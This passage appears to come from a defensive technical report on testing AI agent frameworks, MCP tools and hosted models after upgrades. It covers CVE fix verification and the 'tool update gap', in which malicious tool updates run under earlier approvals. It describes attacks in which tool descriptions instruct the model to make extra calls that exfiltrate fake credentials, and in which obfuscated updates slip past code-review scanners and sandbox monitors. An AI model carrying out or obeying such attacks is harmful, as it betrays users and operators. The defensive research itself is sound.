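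Even if an agent genuinely refuses an attack once, it may not refuse the next time. An attack that works one time in five has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and attackers can often retry. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub, posted detailed comments even when an attack on it failed, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before trying a valuable one.

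The same problem affects comparisons between versions. If an attack works half the time and the upgrade changes nothing, a tester who tries it once on each version will see it work before the upgrade and fail afterwards in one comparison out of four. When checking the framework's own rules, a tester can avoid this uncertainty by sending the harmful tool call straight to the framework instead of waiting for a model to produce it.

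## Running the same test on two versions

A paired-version test sends the same harmless probe to two versions of a framework. If nothing else differs, a change in the result comes from the upgrade, so this test gives the most direct evidence of what the upgrade changed. When the probe goes straight to the framework, one run per version is often enough.

If a probe works on the old version but does nothing on the new one, the cause is unclear. The developers may have added a check, or the upgrade may have broken the test, for example by renaming a function that the test calls.

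### Three verdicts

Garware guards against broken tests with a positive control, a permitted action that must succeed before a negative result counts. The procedure is:

1. Read the advisory, find the code change that fixed the flaw, and state the invariant that the change should restore.
2. Pin the last affected version and the first fixed version, and check both against the package index and the project's history.
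3. Install each version in its own isolated Python environment, and make each run print the version it actually loaded.
4. Run the probe, an action that succeeds only if the framework breaks the invariant, together with its positive control.
5. Record the verdict and the raw output.

The verdict depends on two observations:

| Positive control | Forbidden effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Occurs | Violation |
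| Succeeds | Does not occur | No violation observed |
| Fails | Either | Inconclusive |

The housing association's upgrade from 2.4 to 2.5 confined the attachment reader to its folder. To test both versions, the tester puts a text file containing a random string just outside that folder and calls the reader on it. The control is the same call on a file inside the folder. Version 2.4 returns both files, which is a violation. Version 2.5 returns only the file inside the folder, so the verdict is "no violation observed". If 2.5 had also renamed the tool's filename argument, the old test call would fail on both files, and a tester without a control would record the flaw as fixed. With the control, the verdict would be "inconclusive", and the tester would know to repair the test.

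If the test finds a violation in the first version and the verdict for the second is "no violation observed", the path goes in the removed set. The reverse order puts it in the added set, and two violations put it in the unchanged set. If either verdict is inconclusive, the two versions can't be compared on that path.

If a feature works in only one version, a control that depends on it will fail on the other. The association's calculator, for example, is off in 2.4 and on in 2.5. If the control is a harmless sum, it fails on 2.4, and the pair is inconclusive even though the upgrade opened a path to running code. A better control is a permitted call to another tool, which shows that dispatch and the test itself both work.

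Garware's rule can hide a real violation, because if the forbidden effect occurs but the control fails for an unrelated reason, the verdict is still "inconclusive". Garware accepts this to avoid false reassurance. A tester can find most of these hidden violations by keeping the raw output and investigating any inconclusive run in which the effect appeared.

The probes do no damage. Depending on the invariant, they check whether an inert tool ran, whether a uniquely named file appeared outside its folder, or whether a formula could look up Python's import function, which the probe does not call. Each run of the PraisonAI test uses a fresh random token, because a file left over from an earlier run would look like a new violation. Garware got this false alarm when deliberately breaking a test of Agno that used a fixed filename.

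Garware also ran the PraisonAI test through fourteen staged scenarios. Two were healthy runs, two involved leftover markers, and ten were real faults, such as a missing entry point or a failed control. The test gave the correct verdict in the healthy and leftover-marker scenarios and an inconclusive result for all ten faults.

A test can also report a flaw that isn't there, because the test itself produces the harmful effect. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) guarded against this in *x.js* when they assembled 1,159 working demonstrations of flaws in JavaScript packages, some written by a language model. Their rules require the check for the effect to fail when run before the attack. They also bar the attack code from any ability that could produce the effect without the package, so a test for a file-reading flaw may not read the target file directly. Both rules would suit probes of agent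 frameworks.

### PraisonAI at three versions

PraisonAI can load an agent's tools from a local Python file. The fix for CVE-2026-40287 added a setting that operators must turn on before the framework does this. Garware tested the loader reported in the advisory and a separate loader that handles tools named in a template override. The planted file only left markers to show that it had run. The setting was off for the probes and on for the controls.

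| Version | Reported path | Sibling path |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

A tester who only replayed the reported trigger would have declared 4.6.31 fixed, although nearby code still broke the same rule. With the setting on, both loaders ran the planted file, so the negative results came from the new guard, not from a broken loader. OSV's *CVE-2026-44334* (2026) likewise reports that the earlier fix guarded two files but missed a third, which the developers guarded in 4.6.32.

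OSV's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) describes two more places they had missed, in another file, where PraisonAI loaded code from a path given in a configuration file without checking the setting. Those stayed open until 4.6.40. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) lists three earlier rounds of fixes to the same kind of loading, in 4.5.128, 4.5.139 and 4.6.32. Garware knew of the remaining problem, chose not to test it and described it as unfixed, although both databases list 4.6.40 as the fix. The table's last row is therefore right about the two loaders Garware tested, but it does not show that all tool loading was safe in 4.6.32.

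Replaying a published trigger takes little judgement, but to find the sibling, someone had to read the source around the fix and look for other routes to the same operation. Developers can make that search easier by sending every route through one shared check. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, says CrewAI now has common checks on file paths and web addresses that more than 20 of its tools use. A tester can then probe each check thoroughly once and confirm that each tool calls it. CrewAI also has a configuration switch that permits unsafe paths, so the tester has to record how it is set. Centralising checks can still leave gaps. OSV describes PraisonAI's 4.6.32 release as this kind of consolidation, but it missed two places.

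The PraisonAI probes called the loaders directly, and Garware planted the file during set-up. The probes therefore show that the code was present without its guard, but not that an outsider could get a file into place or start the loader over the network, which is the "exposed" condition in the reachability formula.

### How often first fixes fall short

PraisonAI, Langflow and Langroid have each needed a second repair for a flaw they had supposedly fixed. Langroid release 0.59.32 closed a bypass of a fix for CVE-2025-46724, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-25481*. Nobody has measured how common repeat repairs are across agent frameworks, but figures exist for other software.

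Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 vulnerabilities in open-source software with recorded patches. Of these, 1,646 had more than one recorded patch, and the researchers read every case to learn why. In 830 cases the reason was harmless, because developers had to repair several branches or related projects separately. But in 641 cases the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a new bug.

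That makes incomplete fixes about 2.6% of all the patched vulnerabilities, which is probably too low because the study could count only remaining flaws filed under the original CVE number. PraisonAI's remaining flaws received their own CVE numbers, so this method would probably count its patches as a series of complete fixes.

The study gives the time between first and last patch for 518 of the incomplete fixes. Developers finished 336 within a day, but 182 took longer, including 37 that took more than a month. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of repairs to C, C++ and Java projects, used a system that identified 14 gaps in fixes that the projects' developers later closed, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

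Qi and colleagues also tested whether software can find the places a first patch missed. FIRE, a tool that searches for copies of vulnerable code, found 90% of such copies in its developers' own tests but only 52% of the sites that needed a later patch. ReDebug, an older tool, found 17% of those sites. The leftover code often differs too much from the code that developers fixed first for the tools to match it. The study left out large language models because they might have seen the answers in training, so it doesn't show how well current models would do.

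*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably a single proof-of-concept attack can be used to test patches written by AI agents. In the study, 11 agents tried to patch 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original attack, but only 45.3% also stopped related attacks and preserved the program's normal behaviour.

For a security tester, the 45.3% figure overstates the problem, because many of the rejected patches fixed the flaw but broke something else. Averaged over the 11 agents, about 66% of patches stopped the related attacks as well as the original, so roughly a fifth of those that stopped the original were still open to a variation on it. The tasks are also harder than usual, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program crashes, which puts agents that patch the crash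 site at a disadvantage. The most common failure was to add a local check there that blocked one route to the fault and left the others open.

Afonso and colleagues label a patch valid if it blocks their demonstration, and they warn that a valid patch may not close every variant. Their demonstrations still worked against the latest releases of two packages in their collection, although the advisories listed both as patched.

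### Five fixes, before and after

Garware's other five tests compare the last affected release with a later one. They vary the input only on the reported path, so they can confirm that a fix works but would miss a sibling path like PraisonAI's.

| Component | Invariant | Violation | No violation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid file tools (CVE-2026-50181) | Reads and writes stay in the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
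| Langroid expression evaluation (CVE-2026-54769) | A formula cannot reach dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
| Langroid dispatch (CVE-2026-54771) | Only an authorised sender can trigger a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno Python tools (CVE-2026-76832) | Reads stay in the base folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI file writer (CVE-2026-37007) | Writes stay in the target folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

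Langroid 0.65.2 appears on both sides of the table because it fixed the expression flaw, which has the maximum severity score of 10, but still had the dispatch flaw. According to *CVE-2026-54771 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database, the dispatch flaw let people using a Langroid chat interface trigger tools by typing a structured tool call, even if the developer had not offered the tool to the model. Garware's probe sent an inert tool a call marked as coming from a user, and the control sent the same tool a call from the model. The control worked in both releases, so the fix distinguishes between senders and doesn't just disable the tool.

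According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), the expression flaw affects only agents that run with full evaluation switched on, and Garware tested it that way. With the same setting, the probe also succeeded on 0.59.31 and 0.59.32. Garware doesn't count the result on 0.59.32 as an incomplete fix, because the earlier repairs concerned the default mode, and full evaluation was documented at the time as a mode for trusted input. Only the later advisory treated the exposure as a vulnerability.

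The published range of affected versions for the CrewAI flaw wrongly ended at 1.10.2rc1. Garware blames third-party databases for that limit, but it appears in the description of MITRE's record, which OSV's *CVE-2026-37007* (2026) reproduces. Garware did not test every pre-release between 1.11.0 and 1.11.1, so the fix may have arrived slightly before 1.11.1.

Garware left out a similar case in LlamaIndex. An advisory lists version 0.12.41 of the core package as the fix for a path traversal vulnerability, but the function it names is byte-for-byte the same in 0.12.40. The change could be in a caller or in the packaging. Comparing the source did not settle this, but running a probe on both releases probably would.

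For Langroid's expression and dispatch flaws, Garware also passed ordinary message text through the framework's normal parsing and got the same verdicts. An attacker's message can therefore reach those sinks if the application accepts messages from strangers. The three file-tool tests called the tools directly and ran only on Windows, and file paths behave differently on other systems.

This is a small pilot. Garware picked the cases because they were recent and easy to reproduce offline, so they can't be used to estimate how many fixes fail. Only PraisonAI had a blocked path and an open sibling in the same release. Garware ran every test, with AI assistance, and nobody else has reproduced them. Garware discovered one of the five flaws and included it as a calibration check. The report also omits how long the work took, which a team would want to know before adopting the method.

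### Following an effect to the model

An agent framework installs many packages that its developers did not write, and a known flaw in one of them may or may not affect a real task. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents OSCAR, a system that tests this by running the same complete agent task twice, once with the vulnerable package and once with the fixed one. The tool input, settings and outside services stay the same.

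OSCAR first uses the advisory and the patch to identify the conditions that trigger the flaw and the behaviour that the fix removes. It then records each run as a graph that links program operations, files and other resources, tool results, the framework's processing of those results, and the text that the model receives. Comparing the graphs produces many differences, since two releases rarely differ in only one respect. OSCAR keeps the differences that fit both the trigger and the fix, and takes the earliest security-relevant one as the cause. It then traces the effect forwards to the last point where it is still recognisable.

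In one test, an agent took a screenshot through mobile-mcp, a tool server for controlling phones, with an output path outside the intended folder. Version 0.0.48 wrote the file there, and version 0.0.49 blocked the write. The vulnerable version's tool result contained no evidence of the misplaced file, so anyone testing the agent only by reading its replies would have missed the flaw.

Another test compared two versions of Requests, a common Python package for fetching web pages. Version 2.32.3 sent the wrong stored credential to a server the researchers controlled. The credential then came back in the tool result and went into the next request to the model. Version 2.32.4 did not send the credential.

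Before building OSCAR, the researchers studied 52 known vulnerabilities in 49 projects that agents use. They created inputs and environments to trigger each flaw, and 51 of them had a real effect. The effects travelled different distances:

| Furthest point the effect reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| The text the model receives | 32 |
| The tool's result, but not the model | 15 |
| Programs, files or outside systems only | 4 |

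In the 15 cases that stopped at the tool's result, the framework had removed the sensitive text or lost it when converting an image or embedded file. A new release of the framework could therefore let the effect reach the model even if the flawed package stayed the same. The researchers set up every case to succeed, so 51 out of 52 is not the chance that a vulnerable package does harm in ordinary use.

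They then tested OSCAR on 50 new cases, 28 with a real effect and 22 without. It found 27 of the 28 and raised one false alarm, for an F1 score of 96.4%. (F1 combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real effects found.) A check of whether the vulnerable code was reachable found all 28 but also flagged 16 of the 22 cases with no effect. In nine of those 16, the task reached the vulnerable code without meeting the trigger condition, and in the other seven the code ran without doing any harm. AgentFuzz had an F1 score of 88.5%. It missed five effects, which changed a file or other stored state without giving a signal it could detect.

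Removing the run on the fixed version lowered OSCAR's score to 88.1% and raised its false alarms from one to five, which is direct evidence for testing both versions. Keeping both runs but removing the information about the patch lowered the score more, to 84.7%. A tester therefore needs to know what the fix was supposed to change, or they can mistake an unrelated difference between the releases for the flaw.

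Tracing how far an effect travelled was harder. OSCAR placed 24 of the 28 correctly, put three at the wrong stage, and could not place the remaining one. The three errors occurred because it wrongly determined whether data that had changed form still carried the effect.

Ji and colleagues also tried OSCAR on ARIS, a system that coordinates agents to carry out research, using five agent frameworks, including PraisonAI. A scan of the installed packages found 303 distinct CVEs. The researchers narrowed these to 25 instances where normal use could reach the vulnerable function, and ran each version three times. OSCAR found a real effect in nine instances, and a manual check confirmed them all. Five of these effects reached the model. The other 16 instances could still be harmful, because some lacked enough evidence for a decision and others might respond to a different input. The nine effects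 depended on conditions the researchers had arranged, such as a stored credential in the right place.

OSCAR needs a known flaw and a fixed version to compare against. It would not detect the calculator that the housing association's upgrade switched on, because no advisory describes it. A probe that tests the rule about formulas would detect it, if someone had written one before the upgrade.

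## Changes that arrive through tools and models

A team normally runs a paired-version test when it upgrades its framework, but tools and models can also change between upgrades. In the reachability formula, the version v then stays constant while the deployment d, which includes the connected tools and the model, changes.

Suppose the repairs assistant books contractors through a tool on an outside company's MCP server. If the company adds an argument to the tool, rewrites its description or replaces the code behind it, the assistant's attack surface changes, even though the housing association has pinned its framework at 2.5 and edited nothing.

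### How often tools change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry, a directory from which users install servers. Of these servers, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or network endpoints. In 40.6% of servers, at least one change left every identifier the same, so a client that tracked only names would miss it. Most of these changes were rewritten descriptions, which are often harmless. But 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote endpoint to a different host, and MCP has no way to notify clients that have already installed the server. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine migrations, though neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

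The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so Kraishan's figures leave out changes to the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked tools and found that the latest server versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

Adding a single argument to a tool can weaken an operator's existing restrictions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the command interpreter. Every old call still worked, so the update would pass a compatibility test. But if an operator had restricted commands with one interpreter in mind, that restriction no longer determined what could run.

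Pinning the server may not prevent such changes either. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server that James Lagermann found in a lab at the security company Corelight. The server was pinned to one release but ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library. The program that launched the server ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency, and fetched the current versions each time it rebuilt the environment. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers and found that, for 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build.

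A remote tool's behavior can change without a visible release. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical calls to tools on 16 MCP servers. From day 22 onwards, seven tools returned different output, although every recorded server version was unchanged. Different output isn't necessarily unsafe, but the version numbers would not have alerted an operator to the change.

### The tool update gap

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo et al., 2026) uses the term "tool update gap" for a weakness in how frameworks handle permission. A user approves a tool once, and the framework attaches the approval to the tool's name. When the publisher replaces the tool's code, the new code runs under the same approval. Some frameworks also ask the user to confirm each call, but the user then approves the call and its arguments, and has no reason to examine the code again.

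Ameur and colleagues checked whether clients ask for approval again when a tool's input schema (the formal description of its arguments) starts to accept more than before. They ran four products against a test server that changed a tool mid-session, read the source of one more, and relied on documentation for three. Six of the eight did not ask again, and the researchers could not determine from the documentation what the other two, Cursor and Claude Desktop, do. VS Code derives a tool's identifier from its name, so approvals still apply after the schema changes, and Claude Code's documentation describes permission rules that match tool names.

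Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a related flaw in 2025. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found that Cursor asked developers to approve each MCP server listed in a project's configuration file, then attached the approval to the entry's name. If someone with write access to a shared repository replaced the approved command, Cursor ran the new one without asking. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected. In version 1.3, Cursor asks again after any change to an entry, even an added space, although the release notes did not mention the flaw. The fix checks only the entry's text, so it does not detect a change to the code of a package that the entry tells Cursor to run.

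According to Postmark, an email delivery company, someone published an npm package called "postmark-mcp" that impersonated it. The package attracted users over 15 clean versions, and a security review of any of them would have found nothing wrong. Version 1.0.16 then began sending blind copies of users' emails to an outside server.

Most malicious tools are probably malicious from their first version. The security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 82% of the malicious MCP servers were malicious in the first version the company observed. That figure may overstate the share that were malicious from the start, since some servers could have turned malicious before the company first looked at them. Even so, checks on updates can only supplement checks at installation.

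### Four conditions in seven frameworks

Kan and colleagues tested the gap in Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. In the first experiment, a user asked the agent to tidy some text with an installed tool. The malicious version of the tool was also designed to send a file of fake credentials to a test server, place an order through a test service, or overwrite an unrelated research note. All the targets were artificial and isolated.

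The researchers tested malicious tools under four conditions. The tool was either malicious at installation or harmless until an update, and it acted either through its own code during an ordinary call or through instructions in its description for the model to make an extra call. They ran five rounds of 20 tasks for each combination of framework, attack aim and condition, or 2,100 tasks per condition, all with the model GLM-5.3-Flash. An attack counted as successful only if the test server, the test service or the file itself showed the intended effect.

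| When the tool became malicious | Successful attacks when it acted in its own code | Successful attacks when it acted through instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| At installation | 0 of 2,100 | 60 of 2,100 (2.9%) |
| By update | 2,098 of 2,100 (99.9%) | 424 of 2,100 (20.2%) |

The numbers for installation are low because the researchers added an automated code reviewer, which examined each tool before first use and stopped nearly all the malicious ones. The frameworks do not do this by default. In the update conditions, the reviewer examined the harmless first version but never saw the malicious second one. The two rows therefore compare reviewed and unreviewed malicious code. They don't show that the frameworks themselves resist tools that are malicious from the start.

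All seven frameworks ran the new code under the old permission, which is more informative than the 2,098 successes. Those successes, which the paper rounds to 100%, are unsurprising because code that a framework runs will do what its programmer wrote. The agent also returned the correct tidied text in 99.6% of the tasks, so a user would rarely have noticed a problem.

Attacks through instructions depended on the model making an extra call, and the framework strongly influenced whether it did. With the same model, the agent made the call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code and in none of 300 in OpenCode. The 20.2% figure also understates the harm, because in many tasks the agent overwrote the research note with the wrong text, which the researchers counted as a failed attack. Counting every overwritten note would raise the figure to about 30%.

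Kan and colleagues give a lower overall figure for updates that act in the tool's own code: 97.6% of attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 95.9% of the normal tasks. The figure is lower because it includes a second experiment, in which they repeated the credential attack in all seven frameworks with three other model settings: Qwen-3.8-27B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without extended reasoning. Attack success averaged 95.2% across those 21 combinations. Both overall figures average these results with those from the first experiment's 21 combinations of framework and aim.

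In several combinations, attack success and normal completion both fell to 80%, which suggests that the drop came from the agent failing to use the tool properly rather than from the other models resisting the attack. A third experiment, with different tools, supports this explanation. In 33 calls to a tool that computes statistics from tables, the model passed malformed data, so the tool produced neither statistics nor the malicious effect.

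The experiment does not measure how often such attacks happen or how quickly real installations pick up a malicious update. The researchers wrote the tools and triggered each update themselves, using the framework's own way of reloading or reconnecting a tool. They also answered any requests to confirm individual calls.

### What it costs to check updates

Kan and colleagues then tried three ways of checking an update before or while it runs.

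The simplest check rejects an update if the new file differs too much from the approved one. The researchers measured the difference with TLSH, a kind of fingerprint that is similar for similar files, and allowed an update only if the distance d between the old and new fingerprints was below a threshold t. They tested this rule on three malicious updates, one for each aim, and 40 legitimate ones, of which 20 were small edits and 20 were new features.

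| Threshold t | Malicious updates blocked (of 3) | Legitimate updates blocked (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 3 | 22 |
| 233 | 1 | 0 |

No threshold separated the two groups. Stopping all three malicious updates also meant rejecting all 20 new features and two of the small edits.

These numbers depend on the test tool, whose file was only 808 bytes long, so any addition changed a large part of it. A threshold of 145 would have blocked only one of 18 real updates to the AWS and GitHub MCP servers. But a harmful change is also a smaller part of a large file. When the researchers made malicious variants of two files from real projects, the distances were only 9 and 3. In an ordinary GitHub release, 16 of the 17 files had distances between 1 and 14, so a threshold strict enough to catch the variants would also reject much routine maintenance.

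Cisco's MCP Scanner reviewed code by using GLM-5.3-Flash to judge whether it matched the tool's stated purpose. It rejected 98.3% of readable malicious updates and accepted all 100 readable legitimate ones. When a program had obfuscated the code to make it unreadable, the scanner rejected only 6.7% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. The scanner also rejected seven of 100 obfuscated legitimate tools and could not reach a verdict on two. A stronger model might do better, but the researchers did not test one in this role.

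Two other scanners could not distinguish malicious updates from legitimate ones. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every obfuscated one, whether malicious or not, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector did the opposite. An operator could reasonably adopt SkillSpector's behavior as a policy and refuse all obfuscated updates, but would lose tools whose publishers obfuscate code to protect their intellectual property. The reviewer would then see only readable code, which it handled well. It needs to read whole files, though, because it accepted all 15 readable malicious samples when it received only the first 2,000 characters.

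The third check runs the updated tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a monitor records what the tool does. Obfuscation did not matter here, because the monitor does not need to interpret the code. The check raised an alert in all 30 runs of malicious updates and in none of the 30 runs of harmless tools.

A sandboxed run can reveal only behaviour that occurs during that run. The researchers made one update that misbehaved only on certain inputs, and the monitor raised alerts only when the test included those inputs. Another update did nothing harmful in any of ten sandboxed runs but carried out its attack in all ten ordinary runs. Code review caught the readable version of that update but missed the obfuscated version, which got past both the sandbox and the review.

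Kan and colleagues also cite time and expense as drawbacks of sandboxing. In a test with long documents, each audit took about 113 seconds and cost 0.7 cents in model fees, compared with 18 seconds and 0.5 cents for a code review. These amounts are trivial for a single update but would rise with many tools and test inputs. The undetected update shows that more inputs would not always help.

### Attaching approval to code

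Kan and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. First, approval should apply only to the exact code that someone examined. The framework would compute a hash (a short value that changes if the content changes) of the tool's code and all its installed dependencies, and a different hash would cancel the approval until a new review. The hash must include the dependencies because they can change while the tool's own release stays the same, as happened with the Corelight server.

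Second, the framework should limit what each tool can do while it runs. A hash identifies code but doesn't show that it is safe, and a publisher can also sign a malicious release. Tidying text requires no network or file access, so denying both would have stopped all three attacks in the experiment. Tools that do need such access require finer limits. The fake Postmark package needed permission to send email, so a rule allowing or forbidding email would not have helped, but a list of permitted recipients could have. Kan and colleagues argue for this remedy from their results but did not test it.

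Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, had already proposed a different way to make changes visible: signed tool definitions. A definition contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. The publisher signs it with a private key. The user's client then works as follows:

1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
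2. It looks up the definition that the user approved earlier. If the version number is the same but the content has a different hash, it reports the change and asks again.
3. If the version number is higher, it asks the user to approve the new version.
4. It stores the approved version, its hash and its permissions for the next comparison.

ETDI ties a tool to its publisher, which a hash of the code does not do. An impostor without the publisher's key could not produce a valid signature. But Bhatt and colleagues sign only the tool's definition and, optionally, a hash of the interface specification of the service behind it, not the running code. In Kan and colleagues' main condition, the malicious update kept the same name, description and inputs, so the signed definition would still match and the client would not ask for approval again. ETDI requires a new version when the functionality changes,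 but a dishonest publisher can ignore that requirement.

Hashing works only if the operator has the code. Ox Security found that 67% of MCP servers ran on infrastructure controlled by their publishers, where nobody else can verify which code is running. For those tools, an operator can check the definition, sample the behaviour as *ProbeID* does, and restrict the data and credentials that the agent sends.

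People who receive too many approval requests tend to accept them without reading. Ameur and colleagues counted how many requests different rules would have generated for existing tools in 604 releases of 39 MCP servers, published over 21 months.

| When the client asks again | Requests | What it accepts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
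| The input schema changes | 1,197 | The same, plus changed descriptions |
| The schema may accept new values (SchemaCaps) | 645 | The same, plus changes that only narrow the inputs |
| Old calls would stop working | 617 | 412 changes that widened what the tool accepts |

SchemaCaps, the researchers' own rule, generated only 28 more requests than the compatibility rule and caught all 412 widening changes. Many of those changes were probably harmless. By the researchers' labelling, at least 76 added or widened an argument that affects what the tool acts on, where data goes or how the tool runs. Most of these came from two packages. Nobody has tested how users respond to the requests.

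Even the strictest rule in the table would miss an update that changes a tool's code but not its definition. A proposal to make MCP servers publish a hash for every tool was still open on 1 May 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026).

### When the model changes

Switching to a new model doesn't change the framework's code or tools, but it may change the text that the framework has to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) looked for such changes across seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, all since superseded. They wrote 25 prompts asking for code that handled logins, validated data or produced structured output such as JSON. They ran each prompt three to five times and checked the results with automated tests and by hand.

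The models' code for database queries and logins stayed stable. Structured output varied more:

- Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early in JSON tasks.
- Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 changed the types of exception, the signals that a program raises when something goes wrong.
- Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an additional layer of metadata.
- For a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns.
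- Some models added explanations when the prompt had asked only for code.

Chishti and colleagues describe this exploratory test as manual and limited in scale. It shows that these kinds of difference occur, but the researchers do not report how often. Identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so some differences between models may be chance. The researchers used Claude's public web interface, which does not show exact model versions or offer settings that make the output repeatable. Some comparisons are between small and large models, and an operator would not usually treat a switch between those as an update.

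Such differences matter for security when a check depends on the form of the model's output. Suppose the housing association's developers wrote a check that parses the model's output as JSON and confirms that the filename is inside the work-order folder. A new model wraps the same request in another layer, and the check no longer finds the filename. If the check rejects anything it can't read, the assistant stops writing work orders, which is inconvenient but safe. If it treats a missing filename as nothing to check, the request goes through. A more tolerant part of the program might then find the filename and write the file, breaking the invariant even though the developers changed only the name of the model.

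Changes in error handling can have a similar effect. If a program runs model-written validation code and blocks an action only when that code raises one particular exception, a different exception may let the action through or crash the program.

The safest place for the check is on the arguments the framework is about to pass to the tool, after all parsing. The check then applies to the real filename, however the model formatted it. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that model updates can break JSON parsing and recommends modes that force the output to follow a fixed structure. These modes prevent the wrapper problem, but a correctly formatted request can still contain a harmful filename.

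Operators don't always choose when the model changes. Chishti and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic on three bugs that degraded Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 without changing the interface developers used. One of the bugs misrouted up to 16% of requests. In a test by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change to the service, but their results also varied between identical runs, so chance could explain a single failure.

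*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) has stronger evidence, though from one case. Its experiment used GPT-4o to evaluate other agents' output and measured how strongly the evaluator's preferences influenced those agents. The influence appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June, under the same dated model name. The researchers concluded that the provider had silently updated the model. Many operators use one model to judge whether another model's actions are safe, and a similar shift could weaken that safeguard without any visible change. Operators can check a downloaded package against its recorded hash, but for a hosted model they have only the provider's name for it and the results of their own tests.

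## What continuous testing of upgrades requires

A team can notice changes in its framework, tools and model only if it tests routinely. The six steps below form one such routine, but each of the studies behind them covers only one or two steps.

| Step | Reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start a test when the framework, a dependency, a tool, the model or the configuration changes | Any of the five can open a path while the other four stay the same | Documented cases, but no measure of how many flaws the triggers would catch |
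| 2. Record the versions, tools, endpoints and defaults that actually load | The files that declare them can be wrong | Documented cases |
| 3. Compare the record and the code with the previous release, and look for sibling paths | Release notes leave out unchanged paths and many new defaults | Tests of code scanners, mostly on single releases, and one small pilot that found a sibling path |
| 4. Choose tests by version, configuration and path | The full set of combinations can be too large to run | Tests on general quality benchmarks, not on security |
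| 5. Run boundary tests separately from tests with a model | A boundary test gives the same answer each time, while a model test gives a rate | A small pilot for boundary tests, and standard statistics for rates |
| 6. Set a release gate and a way back | Test results protect nobody unless they can stop a release | Recommendations only |

### What should start a test

A changed lock file shows that the framework or a dependency has changed. To detect changes to a tool, the team can check the hash that ties an approval to the tool's exact code. If that code runs on someone else's server, the team can check whether the tool's definition has changed.

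"Configuration" has to cover more than the settings file. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) points out that a new prompt template or an updated document collection can alter an assistant's behaviour without any change to the application's code. In *Recursive Governance*, a proposal for financial institutions, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) suggest storing a hash of each approved system prompt and checking the prompt in use against it at every call.

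A hosted model can change while keeping the same name, so the team also needs a small set of tests that runs on a schedule. A new advisory should trigger a test too, even if the installation hasn't changed, because it may describe an attack path the team hadn't looked for.

### Recording what runs

The record should come from the running program, not from the files that describe it. It needs the version of every loaded package, the tools the framework offers the model, the addresses that accept requests, and the value of every setting, including defaults. Questioning the agent can add tools to the list, but it misses some.

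A project's settings files alone may not show how its update tool behaves. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has a "cooldown" option that makes it wait before proposing a new release. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose settings file said "default: 4" where Dependabot expects "default-days: 4". Dependabot did not recognise the setting and applied no delay, although anyone reading the file would have expected four days.

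The same thing can happen in an upgrade when a framework renames a setting. Suppose the housing association turned off the risky calculator in version 2.5 of its framework and now moves to 2.6. Its record might show these differences:

| Recorded item | Version 2.5 | Version 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PDF parser | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Calculator | Off, set by the association | On, because 2.6 renamed the setting and ignores the old name |
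| Addresses that accept requests | Email | Email and a debug page |

The association's own settings file is identical in both versions.

### Comparing with the previous release

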